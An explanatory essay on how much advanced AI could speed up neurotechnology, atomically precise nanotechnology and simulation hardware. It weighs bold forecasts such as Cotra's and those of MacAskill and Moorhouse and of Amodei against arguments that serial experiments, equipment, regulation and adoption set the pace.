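# How advanced AI could change the timelines of neurotechnology, nanotechnology and simulation hardware, and the physical limits on any speed-up

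## Three technologies and what could slow them

Some forecasters expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to sharply speed up progress in neurotechnology, nanotechnology and simulation hardware. Neurotechnology here covers brain-computer interfaces, which connect a living nervous system to a computer, and brain emulation, which would reproduce the working of a particular brain in software. Nanotechnology here means atomically precise manufacturing, or making objects by controlling where each atom or molecule bonds. Simulation hardware is the chips, memory and power supply that emulated brains or detailed simulated worlds would need. All of these exist in some early form in late 2026, but their mature forms have usually looked decades away. The dispute is over whether AI will shorten that time to years.

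In one of the boldest forecasts, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, expects a vast population of superhuman AI systems to develop molecular nanotechnology (another name for atomically precise manufacturing) "a year or two" after such systems take over invention. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, quotes her and splits the claim in two. The first part is that AI would far outrun human experts soon after it automates AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AI experts could build almost anything within a couple of years. Hardly anyone has checked the second part, because that requires working out how hard each technology is. Epoch AI wants people to pick a technology, define it concretely and fix some assumptions about the AI before estimating the time. The definition matters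 because "nanotechnology" and "brain-computer interface" both cover things that exist today and things that nobody yet knows how to build.

Advanced AI is a realistic premise. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have solved major open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of AI research itself. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the products of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, including its own AI. But all of this is work on a computer, and AI may not make the same progress where the work involves brains, silicon surfaces and chip factories.

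### What exists and what the goal is

A brain-computer interface records from or stimulates the nervous system and connects it to a computer. The company Neuralink makes a version in which a surgeon sets an implant in the skull and a robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the brain. Software then infers the person's intended movement and turns it into a command, such as moving a cursor. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) also reviews designs that sit on the brain's surface and others that sit inside its veins. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman reported in November 2026 that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies and that the device remained experimental.

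These implants give people with severe paralysis another way to use a computer. The more ambitious goal is a different kind of device, a fast, rich link to a computer that healthy people would choose to have. In *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient, Vance writes that the company's founder, Elon Musk, believes humans and machines will become one. Fortune (2026) reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in a 2005 book, predicted this merger for around 2045.

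*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes brain emulation from simulation, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation also carries out the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

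To build an emulation, researchers would first record the activity of a living brain. They would then preserve the brain after death, slice and image it, and trace its connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that link them. A computer model would combine the recordings with the map. Researchers have complete connectomes for a worm and a fruit fly, but not yet for a mouse. The goal is to emulate a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons. Any speed-up from AI can be measured against current estimates. According to the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, scientists think that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish could come in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades.

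Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects to a plan that specifies the position of every atom. Its basic operation is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine forms or breaks a chosen chemical bond by moving the reacting molecules into position. Most of what is now sold as nanotechnology works differently. The nanoparticles in a sunscreen or a coating, for example, are made in bulk by chemical processes that control their average size but not the position of any atom. In the most advanced demonstration of mechanosynthesis so far, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) built a pattern of 18 carbon atoms on silicon, placing them two at a time at 4 degrees above absolute zero (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The goal, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s, is a factory of tiny machines that makes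 large products this way cheaply and can also make more factories. Nobody has shown whether such a factory is possible, and if it isn't, AI cannot bring it forward.

Simulation hardware is the least exotic of the three technologies, because companies already sell it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top AI chip can do the arithmetic, but their reference chip holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model would have to be spread over four to seven chips with fast links between them. According to the Allen Institute, a human brain would take something like a whole data centre. Simulated worlds have no natural target size, because the hardware needed depends on how much detail the builder wants.

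### Accelerating a technology and redirecting it

People often conflate two questions in this debate. The first is whether AI would accelerate a technology, so that people reach the same goal sooner. The second is whether it would redirect the work, so that people want a different goal, develop the technologies in a different order, or spend the money elsewhere.

Connectome mapping is a clear example of a technology speeding up while its goal stayed the same. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The cost fell partly because of faster microscopes and partly because of AI that traces neurons through the images.

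AI can redirect work on a technology by changing people's reasons for wanting it. Some people want brain emulation for basic insight, or as a way to test psychiatric treatments without patients. Others see it as a path to AI built like a human mind, which might be easier to align with human values. If powerful AI arrives first by another route, the scientific and medical reasons will remain, but the alignment reason will either lapse or become urgent, and a funder who shares it would spend very differently in each case. This could matter a good deal because the field is tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

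The two effects can also work against each other. AI might halve the cost of an experiment while AI companies hire away the engineers who would have run it. A forecast that covers only the first effect is therefore incomplete.

### What takes the time

Minimum serial time is the time a chain of dependent steps takes no matter how many workers and machines are added. For example, if a cheese needs twelve months to ripen, a second cellar lets the cheesemaker produce more cheese but doesn't make any of it ready sooner.

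A throughput limit is a cap on output that more machines would raise. For example, if a supermarket opens four more tills, the same crowd gets out much sooner.

*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, June 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, who had used a speech implant on his own every day for two years. The record is valuable because it covers two years of use, which could not have been collected any faster. A larger trial would also have been useful, because it would have shown how the implant works in more people, but it would not have produced two-year results any sooner.

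Imaging a mouse brain is mostly a throughput problem. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that it would take 20 electron microscopes running in parallel for about five years. That is 100 microscope-years, so 100 microscopes could in principle do it in one year. The work can be divided this way because chemically fixed tissue keeps, and different machines can image different slices. Recordings of a living brain, however, have to be made while the animal is alive and behaving. Even for fixed tissue, the speed-up depends on how fast factories can build the other 80 microscopes, which are precision instruments.

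The Wellcome figures also show that AI helps most with proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. Human proofreading came to $7–21 billion, compared with $200–300 million for imaging. The work takes skilled observation and reasoning, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have already brought its cost down to about that of imaging. The remaining work is increasingly physical, involving machines and tissue.

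Rules and consent also cause delays. Neuralink had to wait for the US Food and Drug Administration to agree before it could begin its pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that supports an application to sell a device. It now has to find volunteers who qualify and are willing to have the surgery. Silverman notes that even a successful trial would not automatically bring permission to sell. A government can choose to shorten a review, unlike the time a wound takes to heal.

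In practice, delays caused by rules are hard to separate from delays in gathering evidence, because many rules exist to make people wait for evidence that only time produces. Tu finds that the published studies of implants have small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up, and concludes that no single test can establish long-term safety. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that companies in the field are now concentrating on the long-term data that regulators want. If a government abolished a rule requiring five years of follow-up, patients could have the implant sooner, but neither they nor their doctors would learn any sooner what it does in its fifth year.

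Most engineering also goes in loops, and the cycle time is how long it takes to design, make, deliver and test one version of a thing. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in mechanosynthesis. The team had a molecular tool meant to transfer carbon atoms to a silicon surface. It did so in 107 of 197 attempts, but in many others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. To make a tool that would only remove silicon, they used calculated bond strengths to choose a germanium atom to replace with carbon. They also shortened the tool's legs so that it would sit on the surface in fewer ways. Once synthesised, the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

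AI could clearly have helped with the idea, but it would have done less for the synthesis, and the 163 attempts would still have had to happen on a cold surface in a vacuum. AI can save time here by shortening each cycle or by reducing the number of cycles, and the second may save more. Suppose a team needs 20 cycles of ten weeks each, or 200 weeks in total. If design takes four of the ten weeks and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 120 weeks. If better guesses also cut the number of cycles to eight, it takes 48 weeks. How often better guesses can do that is one of the main disputes, and the answer surely differs between chemistry that computers can calculate well and brains that nobody can yet model.

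### How the technologies depend on each other

Progress in each of these fields helps the others. Cowie and colleagues give computing as a main reason for wanting control over single atoms, because devices built that way might be ten times as fast and as energy-efficient as current ones. Such chips would make brain models cheaper to run and AI cheaper too. Finer fabrication, even well short of atomic precision, lets engineers put more electrodes on a probe, build better detectors for the microscopes that scan brain tissue, and pack more memory beside a processor. High-density probes have already raised the number of neurons that can be recorded electrically at once from a few hundred in 2008 to several thousand, and an emulation has to reproduce recordings like these. The chip industry also helps nanotechnology, since the mechanosynthesis experiments use the same crystalline silicon.

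Some of these links matter much more than others. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If that is right, a better scanner would help emulation immediately, but a chip ten times better would do little until researchers had measurements of a whole brain to load onto it.

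The links between these technologies also involve delays. In a June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagined that the world might go from a major breakthrough in materials one year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next. A new material could well make a better electrode, but surgeons would then have to implant it in people's heads and doctors would have to monitor it, which would be hard to fit into a year.

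## The case that AI would compress decades of progress into years

Altman's one-year step from a new material to a new brain interface is fast even by the standards of people who expect AI to transform research. The more careful of them allow about a decade and accept that experiments take time. Their case rests on the claim that a shortage of skilled researchers has held technology back, and that AI will end the shortage.

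William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, make the most detailed case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. By a century of progress they mean what people would achieve by 2125 at the average pace of the past hundred years. To illustrate this pace, they compress the century since 1925 into ten years. On that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon by mid-1929.

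### How fast the supply of researchers could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with AI research effort, which is all the research thinking that AI systems do, measured as the number of human researchers who could do the same work remotely. Two trends increase it. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers of a given ability grow 25-fold a year.

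MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human research effort, because it grows 25-fold a year (an increase of 2,400%) while human effort grows by at most 4%. This difference in growth rates means little while AI does only a small share of the world's research, but it starts to matter at parity, when AI contributes as much as all of the roughly ten million human researchers. If AI reached parity one year and grew 25-fold the next, it would be doing the work of 250 million people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come much sooner.

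Their conservative scenario for the decade after parity assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and that AI's improvements to its own software don't snowball. Each year, efficiency still improves 2.5-fold and the computing power for running AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, the software improvements do snowball, which they consider roughly as likely as not, and research effort grows about a hundred trillion-fold. They don't estimate how much AI researchers better than any human would add, but think it could be a lot.

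### From more researchers to more technology

Ten million times the effort would not produce ten million times the progress. People tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, an effect that economists call "fishing out". Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's work, or "step on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with an equation from growth economics:

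growth rate of technology = α × S<sup>0.75</sup> × A<sup>−2.4</sup>

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so 100 times the effort gives only about 30 times the speed. The exponent −2.4 accounts for fishing out, meaning that the same effort achieves less as technology advances. Both values follow work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on research productivity between 1930 and 2015.

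Making progress ten times as fast for ten years would require effort to jump 21.5-fold at the start, because 21.5<sup>0.75</sup> is 10. Effort would then have to grow 40% a year to keep up that speed as discoveries get harder, which is another 29-fold over the decade and about 620-fold in total. If effort grew smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it would have to double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold in all. In the conservative scenario, effort grows ten million-fold, which by this equation is enough for more than 300 years of progress in ten.

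That margin is the argument's main strength. Even if the conservative scenario is a thousand times too high, the equation still gives a century of progress in a decade. But the equation treats research as if it consisted only of thinking.

### What happens when research needs a laboratory

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs equipment and people to handle it, and that some experiments, such as human drug trials, are hard to speed up. They still expect a century of progress in a decade, partly because enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up the total even if medicine and particle physics stood still. They also think researchers with almost unlimited thinking time would get far more out of each experiment, because it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments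 and analysing the results. People would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories, and simulations could replace some experiments.

The point about averages is fair, but it doesn't help forecast a particular technology. Mathematics and software could make a century of progress in a decade while brain surgery advances at its usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect drug development to speed up less than computer science, and think nanotechnology will probably come late in the process.

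They also put a number on the laboratory problem. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse divide research effort into thinking, with a weight of 70%, and physical work and equipment, with a weight of 30%. The 70% is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the thinking has to grow about 7,000-fold instead of 620-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. (Their main text gives the conservative scenario as ten billion-fold at this point, but their table has ten million, which is what fivefold growth for ten years comes to.)

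This result depends heavily on the form of the equation, in which enough extra thinking can produce any speed of progress, however few laboratories there are. Another footnote uses a less optimistic form, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. In this version, AI researchers first do the work that they can do in parallel, and the remaining work increasingly consists of waiting for experiments that must run in sequence. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed amount to the rate of progress instead of multiplying it.

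With that equation, ten million times the effort raises the annual growth of technology about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6%. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade then "no longer seems clear", especially as this version omits the fishing-out effect. The case is a little weaker still, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows at a steady rate, technology's growth averages about 10.6%, which gives roughly 70 years of progress in ten, still an extraordinary amount. Minimum serial time therefore matters much more to the forecast than whether AI effort grows fivefold or 25-fold a year.

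### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts these limits at the centre of his argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can operate laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world in days and making little difference. He thinks it is useful to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task when everything else stays the same, which he calls the marginal return to intelligence. Similarly, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

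Amodei lists five things that can limit the return:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very intelligent AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
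- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

He expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, AI could find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment, but it could never get around the laws of physics.

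By Amodei's reckoning, more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things. Examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

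He concludes that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, and he applies the same estimate to neuroscience. He doesn't think clinical trials would prevent this. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes a huge study. By contrast, regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months.

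Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because people would still have to build equipment and repeat experiments. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These positions are consistent if the delay is roughly fixed at a few years, because that wouldn't limit how many projects could run in parallel and finish once the delay had passed.

He acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess, and it relies on examples he chose. CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that could have come sooner if someone had thought of it. Discoveries that required better microscopes might suggest a lower figure, at least until AI helped to build those microscopes.

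In neurotechnology, Amodei expects faster progress in tools that record from and stimulate neurons, and he suggests that advances in materials and miniaturisation could lead to better implants. He leaves out "mind uploading", or human brain emulation, although it is one of the technologies people most often associate with the compressed century. He considers it almost certainly possible in principle but thinks it will probably take longer than 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI.

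Amodei doesn't seem to have changed his position much since. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he turns to the risks of AI and repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI. In his review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the essay "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said before.

### Nanotechnology in a year or two

Cotra's forecast of molecular nanotechnology within a year or two is much bolder, and it extends to spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. The forecast assumes a vast population of superhuman AI systems, and in a 2026 post on her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, she describes how that population might come about. At the time, she thought that AI agents doing AI research without humans would probably get stuck within weeks, but she expected them to be able to make at least slow progress alone within a couple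 of years. After perhaps another couple of years, losing the AI systems would slow the research more than losing the people would. Millions of AI systems would then be doing the research instead of thousands of people, and within one more year, people would only get in the way.

Cotra also bases her confidence on economic history. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan …*, she points out that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC and is about 2% in the richest economies today. On this view, growth sped up because more people had more ideas, which let farmers feed more people. If AI systems and robots could make more AI systems and robots, they could restart that loop and run it much faster. People who expect slower change reply that electricity, radio and computers all arrived in the past 150 years, and growth stayed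 at about 2%.

Neither argument gives a reason why nanotechnology in particular should take a year or two. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, does include a calculation. Its author is confident that people would work out molecular nanotechnology within 500 years, so superhuman AI working 100 times as fast might need about five. This assumes that AI can speed up all of the work a hundredfold, including the experiments. With Amodei's tenfold speed-up, the same calculation gives 50 years. The 500 years is also only a period that feels safely long, not an estimate derived from the steps involved.

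Cotra describes a possible route in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Superintelligent systems in a data centre would direct people and robots in laboratory biology research, leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can show that this is very unlikely. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find something eventually, but it might take a different paradigm and decades of work. According to Cotra, Lee had also said he wouldn't be surprised if, within ten years, AI had the mental abilities to run its own supply chain. They therefore disagree mostly about how much those abilities could achieve in the physical world.

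The route she describes also differs considerably from atomically precise manufacturing. A modified cell that copies itself could be very powerful, but it wouldn't show that a machine can build large objects to an atomic plan. If "nanotechnology" covers both, a forecast of it could come true through modified cells while atomically precise manufacturing remained decades away.

### Evidence that AI can outrun experts

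Epoch AI splits Cotra's claim into two parts that need different evidence. The first is that AI would become far more capable than human experts. One piece of evidence for this is how quickly AI has caught up with experts on tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that GPT-4 did little better than random guessing on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, but 18 months later the best models outscored experts with PhDs. By early 2025, only about 200 active users of the programming-contest site Codeforces ranked above the best AI.

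These tests consist of short, well-defined problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a high score on GPQA doesn't mean a model could replace a researcher, who must complete long series of tasks and use knowledge that is hard to write down.

AI has also solved open problems in mathematics, which is closer to real research. But mathematics has no laboratory step. A finished proof only has to be checked, and computers can often do that too. Hardly any of Amodei's limits apply, apart from the difficulty of the problem. Success in mathematics therefore gives almost no evidence of how quickly AI could turn an idea into a working device.

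The first part of the claim is about AI research, which is somewhere in between. It is done on computers, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish. Epoch AI has looked at such bottlenecks and doesn't think they are clearly strong enough to stop AI from improving very quickly.

### Whether enough experts would be enough

The second part of the claim is that a shortage of excellent workers is the main thing standing between people and technologies such as nanotechnology. Epoch AI, which complains that hardly anyone has examined this part, proposes a three-step method for doing so:

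1. Choose one technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward.
2. State what the AI can do. It might, for instance, match a human remote worker while running on a single H100, a common AI chip. The assumptions should also cover how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
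3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Few public studies estimate how soon AI could deliver a particular technology. Economists have modelled how AI would affect economic growth, but we can't tell from a growth rate when anyone could emulate a brain. Others point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is little evidence of what AI could build. Engineers have also drawn up detailed designs for future technologies, and Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a probe design from the 1980s to argue that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe within decades. But such designs rarely include any assumptions about AI. The only public exception Epoch AI can think of is Damon Binder's study of how fast robots could expand a solar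 power system.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for this kind of work. Epoch AI answers with two successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could get a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked examples that worked. The examples also show a limit of such calculations, since Tsiolkovsky could not have used his equation to work out that it would take 41 years. Epoch AI acknowledges that this kind of work is better at finding a plausible route than at giving a date, yet the third step of its own method can require an estimate of how long something will take. Making that estimate would mean listing the experiments and machines along the route and estimating the time for each, and nobody yet has a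 complete list for atomically precise manufacturing.

The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts at nearly all mental work. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter systems surely could too. A negative answer would be less conclusive, because smarter systems might find a route that the expert-level ones had missed. But it would show which step had held them up, and people could then debate that step. For example, whether an AI could design a molecular tool that works the first time is a much more tractable question than what a superintelligence could do.

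## The case that physical steps and institutions set the pace

Even if an AI designed a perfect molecular tool, someone would still have to make and test it. People who doubt that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade point to steps like these. They can accept that AI will think much faster and better than any researcher, because their argument is about how long the rest of the research takes.

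### The arithmetic of the slowest steps

If AI speeds up a share s of a project's calendar time by a factor k, the whole project speeds up by a smaller factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of everything else, s is 0.8. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human (k = 100) would finish the thinking in about a month, so the project would take just over two years and be about 4.8 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would save only about one more month, which would make the project five times as fast.

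By the same formula, AI could fit a century of progress into a decade, a tenfold speed-up, only if it can speed up the steps that take at least 90% of the calendar time. Cutting 500 years of work on nanotechnology to five, a hundredfold speed-up, requires at least 99%.

People can easily overestimate s because it is a share of calendar time, not of work. A loaf of bread may take five hours to make but only half an hour of the baker's work, because the dough has to rise. Similarly, thinking could be nearly all of the work in a biology project while the project's length depends on how fast cells grow in an incubator. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 70% weight for thinking is based on spending, so it is weak evidence about s.

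Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, pictures everything that slows a scientific or engineering problem as a pie chart, and argues that in many problems intelligence isn't the largest slice. He counts insight separately from routine work such as cleaning data, and thinks most scientific problems need nothing close to Einstein's level of insight. If research needs only ordinary insight, AI could take over the thinking sooner, but making it smarter after that would add less. Duraisamy also notes that the slices aren't independent, so a good enough idea could shrink the others.

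That possibility matters because the formula applies only if the steps follow one another, the slow ones stay as slow as before, and the project still needs the same steps. People who expect rapid progress dispute all three conditions. Suppose the two slow years are one spent waiting for a shared microscope and one spent watching how an implant fares in an animal. If the team buys its own microscope, the project takes one year and the speed-up doubles to ten. Robots could also run experiments overnight. A team that had planned to test five implants one after another could test them all at once, provided the later designs don't depend on the earlier results. But the animal study would still take a year unless someone found a quicker test that predicted the same thing.

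AI might also find a project with fewer steps. The formula limits only how much faster AI could complete the same project. In the earlier example of 20 ten-week cycles, it includes the time saved by instant design, but not the further time saved if only eight cycles were needed.

### When a laboratory can move its money

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), builds a fuller model, in which a laboratory can respond to AI by spending its budget differently. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, meaning how much a slow task holds back the rest.

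Jones represents the strength of the bottlenecks with a single number, θ (theta), which sets how the outputs of the tasks combine:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r<sup>θ</sup>)<sup>1/θ</sup>

Here r is the output of each task. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one to a million. If θ is 1, the combined output is the ordinary average, about 500,000, and there are no bottlenecks. If θ is 0, it is 1,000. If θ is −1, it is just under 2, because the task that AI didn't improve limits the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 70/30 split between thinking and physical work corresponds to a θ of 0, so in their calculation enough thinking could always make up for a shortage of laboratories.

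Much of the disagreement therefore depends on θ, which Jones thinks is usually about −1. His main evidence is a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But the estimates are based on differences among researchers, not machines, so they are only indirect evidence about what very productive machines would do.

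He also points to tasks that computers have already transformed. His computer can finish in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy vastly better as a result. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one important part of drug design radically faster without doing much for drug design as a whole. These examples suggest strong bottlenecks, but in each case machines took over only a few tasks, and the optimists expect AI to take over most tasks.

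Jones then works out how much AI could accelerate progress if it were infinitely productive at every task it did. He sets θ at −1 and assumes that people account for two-thirds of research spending, which is close to the figure in rich countries. The other third pays for equipment, buildings, materials and other non-labour inputs. The table shows the largest possible speed-up for a fixed research budget. The row for 50% and the last two rows apply his formula to further cases, and the other rows are his own calculations.

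| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Equipment and other non-labour inputs | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | Half become infinitely productive | 1.44 times |
| None | All become infinitely productive | 2.25 times |
| 25% | All become infinitely productive | 4 times |
| 50% | All become infinitely productive | 9 times |
| 90% | All become infinitely productive | 225 times |
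| 90% | No improvement | 6.25 times |
| 100% | No improvement | 9 times |

A technology that would otherwise take 30 years would take about 21 with a speed-up of 1.44 times, about 13 with 2.25 times, and a little over three with 9 times. The 225-fold speed-up would cut that to about seven weeks, but only if microscopes, centrifuges and buildings became infinitely productive too. If they stay as they are, the speed-up is less than sevenfold when AI does 90% of the human work, and less than tenfold when it does all of it. Jones also notes, without giving a number, that such large multiples are further out of reach where experimental machines remain important. This is the strongest numerical argument for the sceptics, because all three technologies depend on expensive equipment.

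The figures are still higher than the simple formula would give. If AI makes a third of the work instantaneous, the simple formula gives a speed-up of 1.5 times. In Jones's model, the laboratory also spends the money it has saved on the remaining tasks, which makes them 1.5 times as fast, so the total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times. In the ten-year project with eight years of thinking, the limit would rise from 5 times to 25.

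That only works if money can speed up the remaining tasks. More money buys more electron microscopes, so the higher limit is reasonable for imaging a mouse brain. But it doesn't make a patient's two-year results arrive sooner, so the lower limit is a better guide to testing an implant. Jones's model handles limits on throughput well but leaves out the minimum time needed for steps that must happen in sequence.

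### How much AI would need to take over

Jones applies the model to Amodei's idea of millions of AI geniuses in a data centre. With θ at −1, AI would have to take over about half of the research tasks that people now do before a tenfold speed-up became possible, however brilliant it was. If more than half of those tasks had to be done by people in the physical world, the geniuses could not produce that speed-up. Once AI can do more than half, widening the range of tasks it does helps more than improving how well it does them. A tenfold speed-up requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's when AI does 60% of human research tasks, but only about ten times as productive when it does 80%.

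He doesn't estimate a speed-up for any particular field, but he expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the tasks. On this view, AI could speed up the design of brain emulation software enormously and the collection of brain data much less.

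To quantify this, researchers would have to list the tasks in a field and measure how well AI does each one. Jones's example is PaperBench, a test in which AI tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. PaperBench divides the job into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best AI at the time could do 21% of them. That figure is surely out of date, but the method is sound. A similar list for making a connectome would include preparing tissue, running microscopes and correcting the map, and would show how much of the work remained physical.

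Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. Something similar could happen within one technology. For example, better chips alone would do little for brain emulation while brain data remained scarce.

The main reply is that these limits rise as automation spreads. If non-labour inputs also become vastly more productive, halving the tasks left to people quadruples the largest possible speed-up. Going from 90% automation to 95% would raise it from 225 times to 900. If AI and robots took over half of the remaining tasks each year, progress could keep accelerating without the bottlenecks getting any weaker. A strongly negative θ therefore doesn't rule out explosive progress, provided automation spreads quickly enough.

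But if equipment doesn't improve, replacing the last 10% of human work raises the limit only from 6.25 times to 9. To raise it much further, AI would have to make instruments better or cheaper. A richer society could also spend more on research, and in Jones's model doubling the budget initially doubles the rate of progress. However, the model doesn't include the time needed to build the extra laboratories.

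Even a modest speed-up could matter a great deal over a long period. Jones notes that productivity growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would make people about 50 times as rich in 150 years. If the sceptical case is right, AI could still be one of the most important inventions in history, but most physical technologies would not arrive within a few years.

### From invention to use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan focus on what happens after research produces a working invention. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because new technologies pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit.

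In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms, invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Companies then build applications with it, such as a code editor that suggests what to type next. People and firms decide whether to adopt these products, and wider use often depends on changes to organisations, habits and laws. Rapid invention doesn't make the other stages rapid. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so AI's recent successes in mathematics don't refute it.

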